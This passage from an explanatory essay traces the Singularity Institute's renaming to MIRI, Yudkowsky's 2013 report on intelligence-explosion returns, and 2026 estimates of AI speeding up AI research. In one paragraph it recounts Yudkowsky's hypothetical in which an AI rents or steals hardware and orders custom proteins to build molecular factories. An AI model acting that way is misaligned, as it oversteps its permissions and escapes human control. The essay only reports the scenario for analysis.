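He had thought a name change within a year very unlikely, but the sale brought one after seven months. It's less clear why he made that forecast when a buyer was already interested. The talks may have stalled, or not yet touched on the name, or he may not have wanted to discuss them in public. The Institute's web addresses suggest that he meant what he wrote. Timelines found that the Institute moved its website from singinst.org to singularity.org between 16 and 28 June 2012, within days of the post. An organisation that expected to give up the word "singularity" soon would have had little reason to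 do this, unless it wanted to make the address more valuable to a buyer.

Neither side published the price. Muehlhauser called it "a sizable chunk of funding", and the Institute put most of it into a separate fund for researchers working on Friendly AI. The tax filings are some help, but they don't settle the question. Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a web page of data from MIRI's filing for 2014, has these totals for the years around the sale:

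| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $946,356 | $1,633,946 | $1,722,383 |
| Expenses | $955,744 | $1,314,099 | $702,093 |
| Assets at the end of the year | $439,304 | $758,388 | $1,786,783 |

The sale of the Summit brought in roughly $295,000 in 2012, if the Summit and the Institute's other activities earned about as much that year as in 2011. The Institute counted money when it arrived, and its 2012 revenue consisted of $1,057,440 in contributions and about $577,000 from other sources. In 2011, when there was a Summit but no sale, other sources brought in about $282,000. The same filing lists $1,000,268 of "gross investment income" for 2012, against $11 for 2011, but this can't be the price of the Summit because it is more than the Institute received that year from all sources other than contributions.

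More may have followed in 2013, when the Institute had $388,682 of investment income from a source the filing doesn't identify. All of this is rough, because the filing gives two totals for 2013 contributions that differ by $288,000, and the 2012 figure may be off too.

The price would have been good evidence about the Institute's motive. A very low price would mean that its staff probably saw the word "singularity" as a burden, while a high price would suggest that they still thought it was worth keeping. Even then, someone would have to work out how much of the money was for the name and how much was for the conference.

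### The announcement of 30 January 2013

The Institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, eight weeks after the sale. MIRI explained that it had agreed to the change when the university bought the Summit, "to avoid brand confusion between the Singularity Institute and Singularity University". It gave no other reason in the announcement for giving up the old name, and did not mention Kurzweil, accelerating change or any embarrassment about the word "singularity". It wrote that staff and supporters "have positive associations with our original name".

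In most of the announcement, the Institute defends the new name against the complaint that it doesn't explain what the organisation does. According to its market research, this was an advantage. Researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan", and had warned that an organisation's activities can change over time. The Institute adds that universities learned this long ago, and gives five examples of general names. One is the Institute for Advanced Study, which a LessWrong reader had recommended as a model in June.

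The Institute didn't publish the research, so outsiders can't tell how many people it asked or which names it tested. The finding is partly about reputation, because researchers have to tell their colleagues where they work and expected that conversation to be "awkward". The official account therefore includes credibility with researchers as a reason for choosing a general name, but it gives the agreement with the university as the reason for dropping "Singularity".

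The new name was also easy to spell and pronounce, and it reflected "shifting priorities toward more technical research". The Institute tried but could not get miri.org, so it settled on Intelligence.org. According to Timelines, the new site went live between 11 and 28 February. The old address redirected visitors to it until at least 4 July, and by 4 August the university was running the old address. MIRI's *March Newsletter* warned supporters that e-mail to the old addresses no longer arrived.

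Supporters generally took the change well. One suspected that the Institute was trying to shed the negative image of its old name. Another quoted the official reason in reply, but doubted that the change was worth whatever the university had paid. Somebody looked up "Miri" and found an episode of *Star Trek* that the Institute's staff hadn't known about. In it, a catastrophe has killed most of a planet's population, and the crew must convince the surviving children that it will kill them too.

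Fox thought the Institute had got rid of "two taboo words at once". "Artificial intelligence" had had a bad reputation since the early 1990s, when enthusiasm and funding for the field collapsed. He had promoted a software start-up whose founder had a doctorate in computer science, and nobody there used the phrase, even among themselves. "Machine intelligence" was too rare to have acquired the same reputation. Fox had ties to the Institute, but he presented this explanation, that the new name helped its credibility, as his own opinion, and the announcement contains nothing like it. He also thought the new name might be too broad, since it would suit any group working on AI, including one trying to build it quickly.

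### From movement-building to research

The Institute shifted its focus from movement-building to research at the same time as it changed its name. In December, Muehlhauser described the shift to supporters as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He said the Institute had "largely focused on movement-building" for twelve years, through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes, and now had enough supporters to find good researchers among them, if it could afford to hire them.

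The institute gave up two of its main activities in the same year. Singularity University took over the Summit, and the new Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a separate nonprofit with its own funding, took over training in clear thinking. Salamon, who co-wrote the survey chapter, left to run CFAR.

Muehlhauser explained in a reply to Fox that the Institute, whose subject was AI, had taught rationality because it couldn't find enough people who could think about future technology in "non-crazy ways". Yudkowsky set out to create such people, and once he had gathered a community, the Institute went back to AI.

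The Institute's research was mathematical. For a week in November 2012, Yudkowsky and three others worked in Berkeley on a problem about systems that reason about themselves. A sentence such as "this sentence is false" can't consistently be either true or false, and such paradoxes cause problems for any formal system that tries to define truth for its own statements. The group found that assigning probabilities to statements, instead of calling each one true or false, avoids many of these paradoxes. They estimated that they had enough material for one to three papers, and the Institute planned a second, three-week workshop for the following April.

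The Institute's expenses fell by 47 per cent between 2012 and 2013, as one would expect after it stopped running a large conference. Its media director, Michael Anissimov, left in January 2013 because of the sale and what Muehlhauser called "major changes" to its public communications. MIRI featured its research and research advisers prominently on its new home page, and in April Muehlhauser confirmed that it would do less outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

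Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later became one of MIRI's largest donors, says that the Institute changed its name and turned to technical research in 2013, and that before then it mainly communicated ideas about AI safety. This account matches Muehlhauser's and may well derive from it.

But research had been the Institute's top priority on paper since August 2011, when its strategic plan listed "public-facing research on creating a positive singularity" first and the Summit fourth. The Institute could therefore make research its main aim and keep the word "singularity", even in the aim itself. The mathematics of self-reference doesn't require a new name either.

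### Weighing the reasons

The contract best explains the timing. Muehlhauser had wanted to take his time testing names, and without the sale the Singularity Institute would probably have kept its name well into 2013. After the sale it had to change its name, because Singularity University owned the brand. The official reason, that the two names confused people, is true but incomplete. Several people had complained about the confusion, but it had existed since the university opened, and the Institute tolerated it until the university offered to buy the Summit.

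The worry about credibility matters more in explaining why the Institute was willing to sign the contract. Organisations don't usually sell their names, but less than six months earlier the Institute's executive director had wondered in public whether this one was driving away the people he most wanted to reach. Fox celebrated the deal with the words "Coase rules!" The economist Ronald Coase argued that, when bargaining is easy, a right tends to end up with whoever values it most. The university built its whole business on the word "Singularity", while the Institute had begun to see it as a drawback, so both could gain from a sale at almost any price between their two valuations.

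The university wanted the conference and approached the Institute first, so it would go too far to call the sale a plan to gain credibility. The Institute also had good reasons to sell the Summit that had nothing to do with the name. It needed money for researchers, and the conference helped its standing less than one might expect. In notes of a February 2011 conversation with the Institute (Open Philanthropy, 2011), GiveWell's representatives observed that many impressive people were loosely connected with the Institute, for example as Summit speakers, but few explicitly endorsed its mission. One donor was delighted to see the Summit go, having found it bizarre that the Institute gave a stage to people who didn't really agree with it.

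The Institute had larger credibility problems that a new name could do very little to fix. On 11 May 2012, five weeks before Muehlhauser's post, GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky published a long explanation of why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute to donors.

The change in the Institute's work explains much of the new name, including the word "Research", but less of the decision to drop the old one. The change also removed the Institute's main remaining use for "Singularity", which was to attract people to the Singularity Summit. In June, a reader had suggested that the staff move to a new organisation and leave the old name to the Summit. This is roughly what happened, except that Singularity University bought the Summit.

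None of these reasons led the Institute to name itself after Good or his phrase "intelligence explosion", though it put the phrase in the new title of Muehlhauser's online book at about the same time. The market research suggests that this was because a book can argue for a disputed forecast, but naming the Institute after one would have committed everyone who worked there to it, which researchers had said made them uncomfortable.

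The Institute's statement of purpose changed in the same direction. MIRI told supporters in January that its mission "remains the same", but the wording in its tax filings changed. From 2010 to 2012 the stated purpose began with developing "safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence". From 2013 it was to ensure that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact". Like the Institute's early definition of the Singularity, the new wording doesn't depend on a machine improving itself.

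## The 2013 report on returns to reinvested intelligence

Neither Good in 1965 nor Muehlhauser and Salamon in 2012 had shown that the gains from self-improvement would stay large from one round to the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, MIRI's first technical report of 2013, Yudkowsky (2013) spent about 40,000 words trying to work out how anyone could find out whether they would. He began with Good's paragraph and remarked that many people had since questioned the word "unquestionably" in it. He then warned readers not to confuse Good's thesis with a general economic or technological speed-up, "now often termed a 'Singularity'".

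In 2007 Yudkowsky had complained that people mixed up the meanings of "singularity", but he still used the word for one of them himself. In the 2013 report he reserved it for speed-ups, such as the one in Hanson's model of an economy staffed by software copies of human brains. Nobody in that economy is smarter than an existing human, so the model can't show whether smarter designers would build still smarter ones.

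A forecaster can study a speed-up by fitting a curve to past output. Studying an intelligence explosion requires knowing how much more intelligent a mind becomes by using its present intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky called this the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and asked whether the returns are large enough to keep the process going. Sandberg had noted in 2010 that almost nobody had tried to model this.

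### The first nuclear pile

Yudkowsky explained the question using the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. A neutron that hits a uranium atom can split it, releasing more neutrons. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Each extra uranium brick raised k a little by giving neutrons more atoms to hit before they escaped.

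On 2 December 1942 Fermi had his team pull a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in steps of six inches. After each step the neutron level rose and then settled. Fermi predicted that the level would keep climbing after a final step of twelve inches, and it did. It doubled every two minutes, rising about 16,000-fold before the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

The value of k was only 1.0006, so the number of neutrons took about 1,156 generations to double. Each doubling took two minutes because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons are released late, when fragments of the split atoms break down. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived. If k had been 1.0006 from the prompt neutrons alone, those released at the split itself, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a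 second, and all fourteen doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds.

So k determines whether a reaction grows, but its speed also depends on how long each generation lasts. Yudkowsky illustrated the same point with two investments, one that returns a hundredfold in a year and one that returns 0.1 per cent in an hour. Reinvesting the hourly gains would multiply the original sum by about 6,300 in a year. For this reason he expected an AI to rewrite its own program long before it built a chip factory.

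### What k means for minds

For a mind, k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement triggers. To see how much depends on k, suppose the first improvement is worth 1 unit and each round of reinvestment yields k times as much as the round before.

| k | Yield of the fiftieth round | Total if the rounds go on forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost nothing | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 10 |
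| 0.99 | 0.6 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 117 | No limit |

With a k of 0.5, the gains total 2 units, as in the shrinking series that Good's argument failed to rule out. But the total can still be large when k is below 1. At 0.99, the gains also shrink toward zero, but they add up to a hundred times the first gain, which might be enough to far surpass human intelligence.

Chalmers had called the assumption that keeps such a loop going the "proportionality thesis". Under this thesis, an increase in the intelligence of certain systems yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. If every machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one that designed it, fifty generations multiply intelligence by 117.

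This example also shows that k depends on how one measures intelligence. If one counts in steps of 10 per cent, each step leads to exactly one more, so k is 1. If one counts in units of the first machine's intelligence, each step is a tenth larger than the last, so k is 1.1. If every machine added the same fixed amount of intelligence, k would be 1 on the second scale and below 1 on the first. Physicists don't have this problem because they can count neutrons, but there is no agreed scale for intelligence, so even whether k exceeds 1 may have no single answer.

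Yudkowsky said he meant the nuclear pile only as a simple starting point, not as an argument by analogy. Fermi understood uranium well enough to predict which twelve-inch withdrawal of the control rod would make the reaction self-sustaining, but nobody understands thinking that well. Unlike a pile, which can't push its control rods back out, an AI would also look for ways around whatever was slowing it down. Economists routinely study agents that behave like this, which is why "microeconomics" is in the report's title.

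### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

The report describes three possible outcomes, which Yudkowsky treated as points on a spectrum.

In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. The argument for this outcome is that most interesting problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance. An AI that puts work w into improving itself therefore gets back only about log(w). If w is a million, the return is 13.8, using the natural logarithm. Reinvesting that 13.8 along with the original million raises the return by only about 0.00001, so further reinvestment is pointless.

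Yudkowsky imagined a scenario in which engineers build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. The machine achieves less than von Neumann did, because the easy discoveries have already been made, and millions of copies achieve only slightly more than one. Human workers remain cheaper, chip makers lose their reason to build new factories, and life continues much as before for centuries.

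The version Yudkowsky first posted apparently used a different formula. A reader commenting on *New report*, his LessWrong post announcing the paper, objected that the sum log(w) + log(log(w)) + … doesn't converge. For a w of a million, the fourth logarithm is negative, so the fifth is undefined. The version Yudkowsky last modified in September 2013 reinvests the gains as described above, and that series converges.

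In an "intelligence combustion", k is just above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, even though its many clever people reinvest their discoveries. On this view, replacing brains with silicon changes little. A single AI is insignificant beside an economy of seven billion people, so AIs gradually take over mental work and shorten the economy's doubling time to between a month and a year. This would be fast, but people would have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, and noted that Hanson had not confirmed that the description was fair.

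An "intelligence explosion" needs a k well above 1 and short generations, as in a bomb, where k might be 2.3 for prompt neutrons alone. Yudkowsky argues that people reinvested the gains from farming, science and computing but could never give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could do both, and could also improve its basic algorithms. It would start with its own program and whatever hardware it could rent or steal. Once it could predict the structures of proteins, it might order custom-made ones from laboratories by e-mail and use them to build molecular factories.

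Yudkowsky thought this third outcome was the most likely. He added that whether it would be good or bad depended entirely on the AI's goals.

### Leaving intelligence undefined

Muehlhauser and Salamon had started from a definition of intelligence that caused them trouble, because under it a machine that buys more hardware becomes more powerful but not more intelligent. Yudkowsky gave much the same definition, but he called it part of his own theory and advised readers not to assume it when posing the question.

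Yudkowsky compared the problem of defining intelligence to that of early scientists who wondered why fire is hot. If they had first defined fire as the release of phlogiston, a substance that turned out not to exist, they would have built a false theory into the question. They did better to point at the bright, hot stuff coming out of a heap of sticks. Yudkowsky similarly suggested treating intelligence as the "smartish stuff coming out of brains" that can play chess, price bonds and invent guns. Self-improvement then includes anything that increases the supply of that stuff, such as earning money to rent more servers.

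Yudkowsky worried that people could use definitions to prove things about the wrong subject. Matt Mahoney had defined self-improvement as growth in the Kolmogorov complexity of an isolated system, which is the length of the shortest program that can produce it. This provably grows no faster than the logarithm of time. But an AI doesn't have to increase its Kolmogorov complexity to invent a dangerous technology, so the proof doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion.

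Yudkowsky's approach keeps the question open, but without a definition there is no unit, so nobody can say what k is. He partly acknowledged this when he listed the search for good definitions among the problems still to solve.

### Evidence from brains and chess programs

Yudkowsky's main evidence against the fizzle comes from human evolution. If each improvement to the brain had been much harder to find than the last, the later stages should have taken far longer. By his figures, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans.

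Yudkowsky could have picked three fossils that happened to suit him, but he argued that brain size, tools and other traces of intelligence also seem to have increased at a steady or slightly rising rate. He also asked why only one species has come to dominate through intelligence. If returns had been shrinking, chimpanzees would have had time to reach at least the earlier stages of language while human ancestors struggled with the later ones.

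Another argument comes from the mathematics of natural selection. A mutation with a small advantage s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through a population of N individuals, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. With an advantage of 3 per cent and 100,000 individuals, the chance is 6 per cent and the time is 768 generations. If the advantage were a hundred times smaller, the chance would be 0.06 per cent and the time almost 77,000 generations, which at 25 years each is longer than the time since *Homo erectus* appeared. Evolution continued, whereas it would have almost stopped if improvements to the brain had come to give so small an advantage.

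Yudkowsky was proudest of an inference about brain size. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19 per cent. If extra thinking is worth little, natural selection should favour a smaller brain, with the saved energy going to something else, such as the immune system. But human ancestors' brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Better wiring must therefore have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Yudkowsky admitted that this reveals almost nothing about how much intelligence a larger brain adds if the wiring stays the same.

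Yudkowsky called the step from evolution to AI "folding in". Natural selection improved brains from outside, with fairly steady pressure. An AI that redesigns itself applies whatever intelligence it has gained so far, so the pressure grows. If steady pressure was enough for steady progress, growing pressure should produce accelerating progress. An AI too weak to find worthwhile improvements would stall. Few AIs would fall between stalling and accelerating, and any that did would be moving towards an intelligence explosion.

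The best reply to the evolutionary evidence is that humans owe their success to a change that can happen only once. Humans landed on the Moon and chimpanzees didn't, perhaps mainly because humans have language and can build on one another's knowledge. If so, a machine couldn't repeat that gain by being more intelligent. Yudkowsky accepted that such thresholds exist, but found it hard to believe that such a young species had already crossed all the important ones, when humans still can't copy skills directly from one brain to another. His view is a reasonable guess, but fossil evidence can't confirm it.

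Better programming has improved computer chess far more than added computing power has, so chess is weaker evidence for the fizzle than it first appears. Each doubling of computing power lets a given program search a little deeper and adds a roughly constant number of points to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Deep Blue had a rating of around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on an ordinary computer at 2.4 billion. With about a fifth of the computing power, it could have expected to score roughly 95 per cent against Deep Blue.

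The Elo scale also illustrates the problem with units. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and 800 means a hundred to one. The same programs therefore show diminishing returns to computing power in rating points, but much better returns in the odds of winning. People wrote the better chess programs, so the figures measure returns on human effort, not on a program's efforts to improve itself.

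Yudkowsky also listed facts that point the other way. For example, the number of scientific papers grows exponentially, but he suspected that in many fields actual progress was about the same every year. He thought a good theory had to explain all of these cases, since they all happened, and that one couldn't just pick the case most like AI.

### The dispute with Hanson over method

Yudkowsky wanted forecasters to look for underlying causes because surface trends can break when the causes change. He illustrated this with a 2001 conversation with Kurzweil. He asked why Kurzweil's chart continued Moore's Law at the same pace past the point where a $1,000 computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that Moore's Law would keep going because of superintelligence.

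Yudkowsky thought this was backwards. As in his example of 2099, he expected faster engineers to produce a faster Moore's Law, unless chips happened to become harder to design exactly as fast as the designers improved. He acknowledged that Kurzweil had been speaking off the cuff and might since have changed his mind. Yudkowsky had also stopped relying on Moore's Law himself, and now expected better algorithms to matter more than faster chips.

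His more serious opponent was Hanson. The two had argued at length in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, in what people later called the AI-Foom Debate ("foom" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion), and Yudkowsky presented the report as its more compact and coherent successor. Hanson took what psychologists call the outside view, which means predicting from similar past cases. People are better at predicting when they will finish their Christmas shopping if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine this year's trips. Hanson therefore began with past changes in the growth rate, such as those that came with farming and industry. He distrusted Yudkowsky's new abstractions because they were easy to invent and hard to test on a future nobody has seen, and he thought they should first prove useful on familiar problems.

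Yudkowsky answered with an argument that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to fall when inflation rose. When the American central bank tried to exploit this pattern, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the pattern shifted. A pattern is safe to extrapolate only if its causes stay the same, and the growth rates of the farming and industrial eras both came from human brains much like today's.

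Yudkowsky also complained that users of the outside view each choose a different comparison. Kurzweil compared the coming change to the history of computer chips, Hanson to farming and industry, and one online commenter to religious prophecies of a new world, none of which has come true. Yudkowsky had no idea how to settle such a dispute, whereas people who disagree about causes can at least check their claims against evidence. His reply to Hanson is strong on this point, but he conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to scarce data, and he offered no finished model of his own.

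Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most concretely about how to use extra computing power. In Hanson's model, it goes toward more workers. Yudkowsky thought that faster or larger minds would be worth more than additional ones, and better-designed minds more still, since no number of chimpanzees can do the work of a human scientist. He inferred that Hanson considered these other gains small. Hanson, who read a draft, replied that every model has to leave something out, and that leaving a factor out doesn't mean thinking it negligible. Yudkowsky agreed, but pointed out that all the missing factors would speed up growth, so the model's forecast was bound to be too low.

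### Objections from readers

Some LessWrong commenters asked how intelligence adds up across a group. One suggested that teams of up to about five people scale nearly in proportion to their size, while teams of thousands do far worse because newcomers mostly repeat what others have already tried. Another raised a difficulty for Yudkowsky, arguing that if large groups are still cleverer than small ones, an AI might have to surpass the whole community of AI researchers, not just one of them, before it could become the main source of its own progress.

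Yudkowsky answered in the report that seven billion brains, each with 10^14 connections firing a hundred times a second, perform almost 10^26 operations a second, but few people are scientists, and those who are duplicate one another's work and spend most of their time on other things. Garry Kasparov once beat "The World", a crowd of people who chose their moves together, at chess. Yudkowsky suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much effective computing power as humanity actually devotes to a problem like this.

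Another reader wanted more about computational complexity, because Yudkowsky's scenario relies on predicting how proteins fold, which is apparently NP-complete. Somebody replied that cells fold proteins all the time without any new physics. But a cell needs to fold only the proteins it has, while an AI that designs arbitrary new ones might run into the hard cases. DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 largely settled the practical question in 2020, when it predicted most of the structures in an international test with high accuracy. Yudkowsky had used this feat to mark an AI's approach to superintelligence, but AlphaFold 2 is not close to superintelligence and can't redesign itself.

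One commenter noticed that the report often refers to "the intelligence explosion" as if it were certain, although its subject is whether one will happen. Another thought that most of it read like a blog post, which might put off newcomers deciding whether to take MIRI seriously. A third said a competent technical writer could have made it ready to submit to a journal in about a week.

The Institute probably did not adopt Good's phrase mainly to impress academics, or it would have taken more trouble over the form of its longest work on the subject. Yudkowsky did hope to interest economists, and he set up a small mailing list for technical discussion. But the phrase was useful to him because it named a single mechanism, about which he could ask a quantitative question.

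### Estimates from 2025

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, made numerical estimates for a related question in 2025. They considered only improvements in software, and assumed that AI would do all the research while the stock of computer chips stayed fixed. The important quantity, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Better software lets the same chips do more research, so r works much like k, and its threshold is also 1.

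In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden estimated that r would initially be between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 17 months if r is 0.4, a little over five months if it is 1.2, and less than four if it is 3.6. They thought it about 60 per cent likely that such a process would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but about 20 per cent likely that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

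The range from 0.4 to 3.6 includes all three of Yudkowsky's outcomes. The estimates are also based on research done by people, and r may differ when machines do the work. Efficiency means doing the same task with less computing, so a company whose software doubles in efficiency can run twice as many copies of an AI, but Yudkowsky cared most about whether each copy could become a better thinker.

### Anthropic's research speed in 2026

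By late 2026 there was a real case to examine. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated inside one of the leading AI companies. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

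The team measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Outsiders can't check the rest, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

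A faster trend doesn't by itself show that AI is improving AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress on the original index accelerated by 90 per cent in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Researchers can thus nearly double the pace by finding a better method. METR's baseline begins just before that change, so the doubling at Anthropic came on top of most of the earlier acceleration, but the argument that AI caused the doubling depends largely on the redacted evidence.

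If AI did cause it, the help must be considerable. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how considerable. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more computing power as well as from better software. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
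2. Better software takes experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing for experiments doesn't change, researchers have to get through the square of that, or four to nine times as much work.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months it might have to be about tenfold.

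Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own gain at about twelvefold, which is close to Cotra's result. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra called her figure very uncertain.

These numbers make the fizzle hard to believe in its original form, in which AI can't compete with skilled human labour. We can't tell from them whether the loop sustains itself, because METR measured speed, and k depends on what the extra speed leads to. If AI doubles the pace of research and the pace then stays doubled, ten years of progress take five, without an explosion. An explosion requires the better models to raise the pace again, and by enough to make up for the harder problems that remain. Cotra considered it a reasonable default that they would, and wrote that on a naive extrapolation superintelligence would follow within a year.

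O'Shei disagreed in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (2026). AI can write code and prepare experiments in hours instead of days, but the experiments still need chips and electricity, and the queue for chips gets longer when everyone has more ideas to test. Cotra's calculation partly allows for this, but in her simple model, a hundred times as much work with the same chips still makes software improve ten times as fast. If O'Shei is right, additional work eventually makes hardly any difference.

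METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence on the point, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis behind it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted the redaction but found the conclusion convincing. Anthropic was also buying more computing power throughout, whereas Yudkowsky had asked what an AI could achieve mainly with existing hardware and without needing human involvement.

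Improving AI still required people in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI ability, and that its staff judged none of the results useful. A company that improves AI needs such tests to know whether a change has helped. While people have to supply that judgement, AI can keep improving, but only as fast as this slowest necessary step allows, just as the delayed neutrons limited the growth of the reaction in Fermi's pile.

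## Which word others used after 2013

After 2013, many writers used "singularity" or "intelligence explosion", and some used both. METR instead used the plainer word "acceleration" in the title of its 2026 assessment. Writers who used "intelligence explosion" didn't necessarily get it from the Institute, since anyone could read Good's paragraph, and both Chalmers and Bostrom had written about his idea.

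### Bostrom drops the word

Bostrom later gave up "singularity", but in 2009 he was still using it, along with other vocabulary of the Institute's. *Superintelligence*, his short answer to the website Edge's annual question (Bostrom 2009), describes a "seed AI" that improves itself in ever faster cycles and reaches radical superintelligence within weeks or hours. He called this scenario "the singularity hypothesis" and described an intelligence explosion as its result, though the mechanism is Good's. Yudkowsky had used the term "seed AI" in his plan of 1999.

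Five years later, in his bestseller *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) explicitly gave up the word "singularity". He wrote that people had used it in many different senses and that it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these senses and connotations were irrelevant to his argument, so he proposed dropping the word for clarity. He was interested in the possibility of an intelligence explosion, and he quoted Good's paragraph in full.

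Bostrom thus gave both reasons people have suggested for the Institute's change. He presented clarity as the benefit, but he also called the word's associations "unholy", so ambiguity was probably not his only objection.

It is hard to tell how much the Institute influenced Bostrom. The abstract that he and Salamon published in January 2011 already used only Good's phrase, and the book's first pages repeat the abstract's history of growth, including the figure of ninety minutes. But Bostrom had distinguished the main meanings of "singularity" in 1998, two years before the Institute existed. The two groups worked together and most likely settled on the phrase together.

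### Two conversations about "singularity"

Also in 2014, the futurist George Dvorsky and the novelist Ramez Naam debated the word on the website io9, in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*. Naam objected that a mathematical singularity is a point where a value goes to infinity, but a machine twice as smart as a person couldn't necessarily make itself infinitely smart. He also thought the word confused people and had a quasi-religious air, so that they treated the singularity as the answer to illness or climate change.

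Dvorsky agreed to retire the word "singularity". He took the idea seriously and worried about its credibility, complaining that the word's associations had made "Singularity-denialism fashionable".

He preferred the term "Intelligence Explosion" but used it loosely. He first treated it as another name for the Singularity, which he then explained as a "social event horizon", a blind spot in people's predictions. The danger he described was a growing population of specialised programs, only some of which might improve themselves. He was undecided about whether AI would take off quickly, even though the word "explosion" implies speed.

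Agreeing on vocabulary didn't settle their main dispute either, because Naam's objection to Good's argument didn't depend on its name. He doubted that self-improvement would go fast, for much the same reason Yudkowsky had given for why it might fizzle out, and pointed to drug development, where progress had slowed exponentially.

In the written interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky said he had stopped using "Singularity" because it had become a "suitcase word" with too many incompatible meanings packed into it. The interview mentions a film from 2015, so it took place at least eight years after the post on the three schools. He had made the same complaint about "Singularity paste" in 2007, but had kept the word then.

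He had also moved further from Kurzweil. He now thought that the world had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010, and he accepted that productivity was stagnating in developed countries. These views contradict even the core claim of accelerating change, at least for recent decades, but they are consistent with Good's argument.

Horgan had described the Singularity as an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy, and told Yudkowsky so. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can forecast facts by psychoanalysing the people who discuss them, and restated his question about whether *k* exceeds 1. He recommended his 2013 report, which he called informal and "unfortunately probably still the best source out there", so the economists he had hoped to interest had apparently not produced anything better.

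Horgan published Yudkowsky's answers at length on the *Scientific American* website, but kept "the Singularity" in the interview's headline and in his own questions.

### What MIRI called it

MIRI soon used Good's phrase less in its most prominent documents. It titled its 2014 technical research agenda "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose American subtitle refers to "superhuman AI".

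*The Problem* (2024, last revised in December 2025), MIRI's fullest statement of its position, makes its central claim about "smarter-than-human AI". MIRI's researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops it this decade. "Superintelligence" therefore only partly replaced the other two terms. The Institute already used "smarter-than-human" in its earliest years, as part of the definition of the Singularity.

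This wording suits the warning better than either contested term because the danger, like that of the Golem Genie, doesn't depend on how the machine got its power. MIRI also considered the danger urgent because recent progress in machine learning made it "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two.

LessWrong kept "Singularity" as the broader term. Its wiki entry on the Singularity repeats Yudkowsky's three schools and describes the intelligence explosion as the "interpretation of the Singularity" that the site mainly focuses on.

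### OpenAI's singularity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, still used the word "singularity" in 2025. His June essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, combined all three of the meanings that Yudkowsky had separated.

He began by announcing that humanity was "past the event horizon", and then predicted what would follow, although a strict version of the event horizon view holds that nobody can know this. He wrote that AI systems would probably produce novel insights in 2026, that robots might do tasks in the real world in 2027, and that people would still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s.

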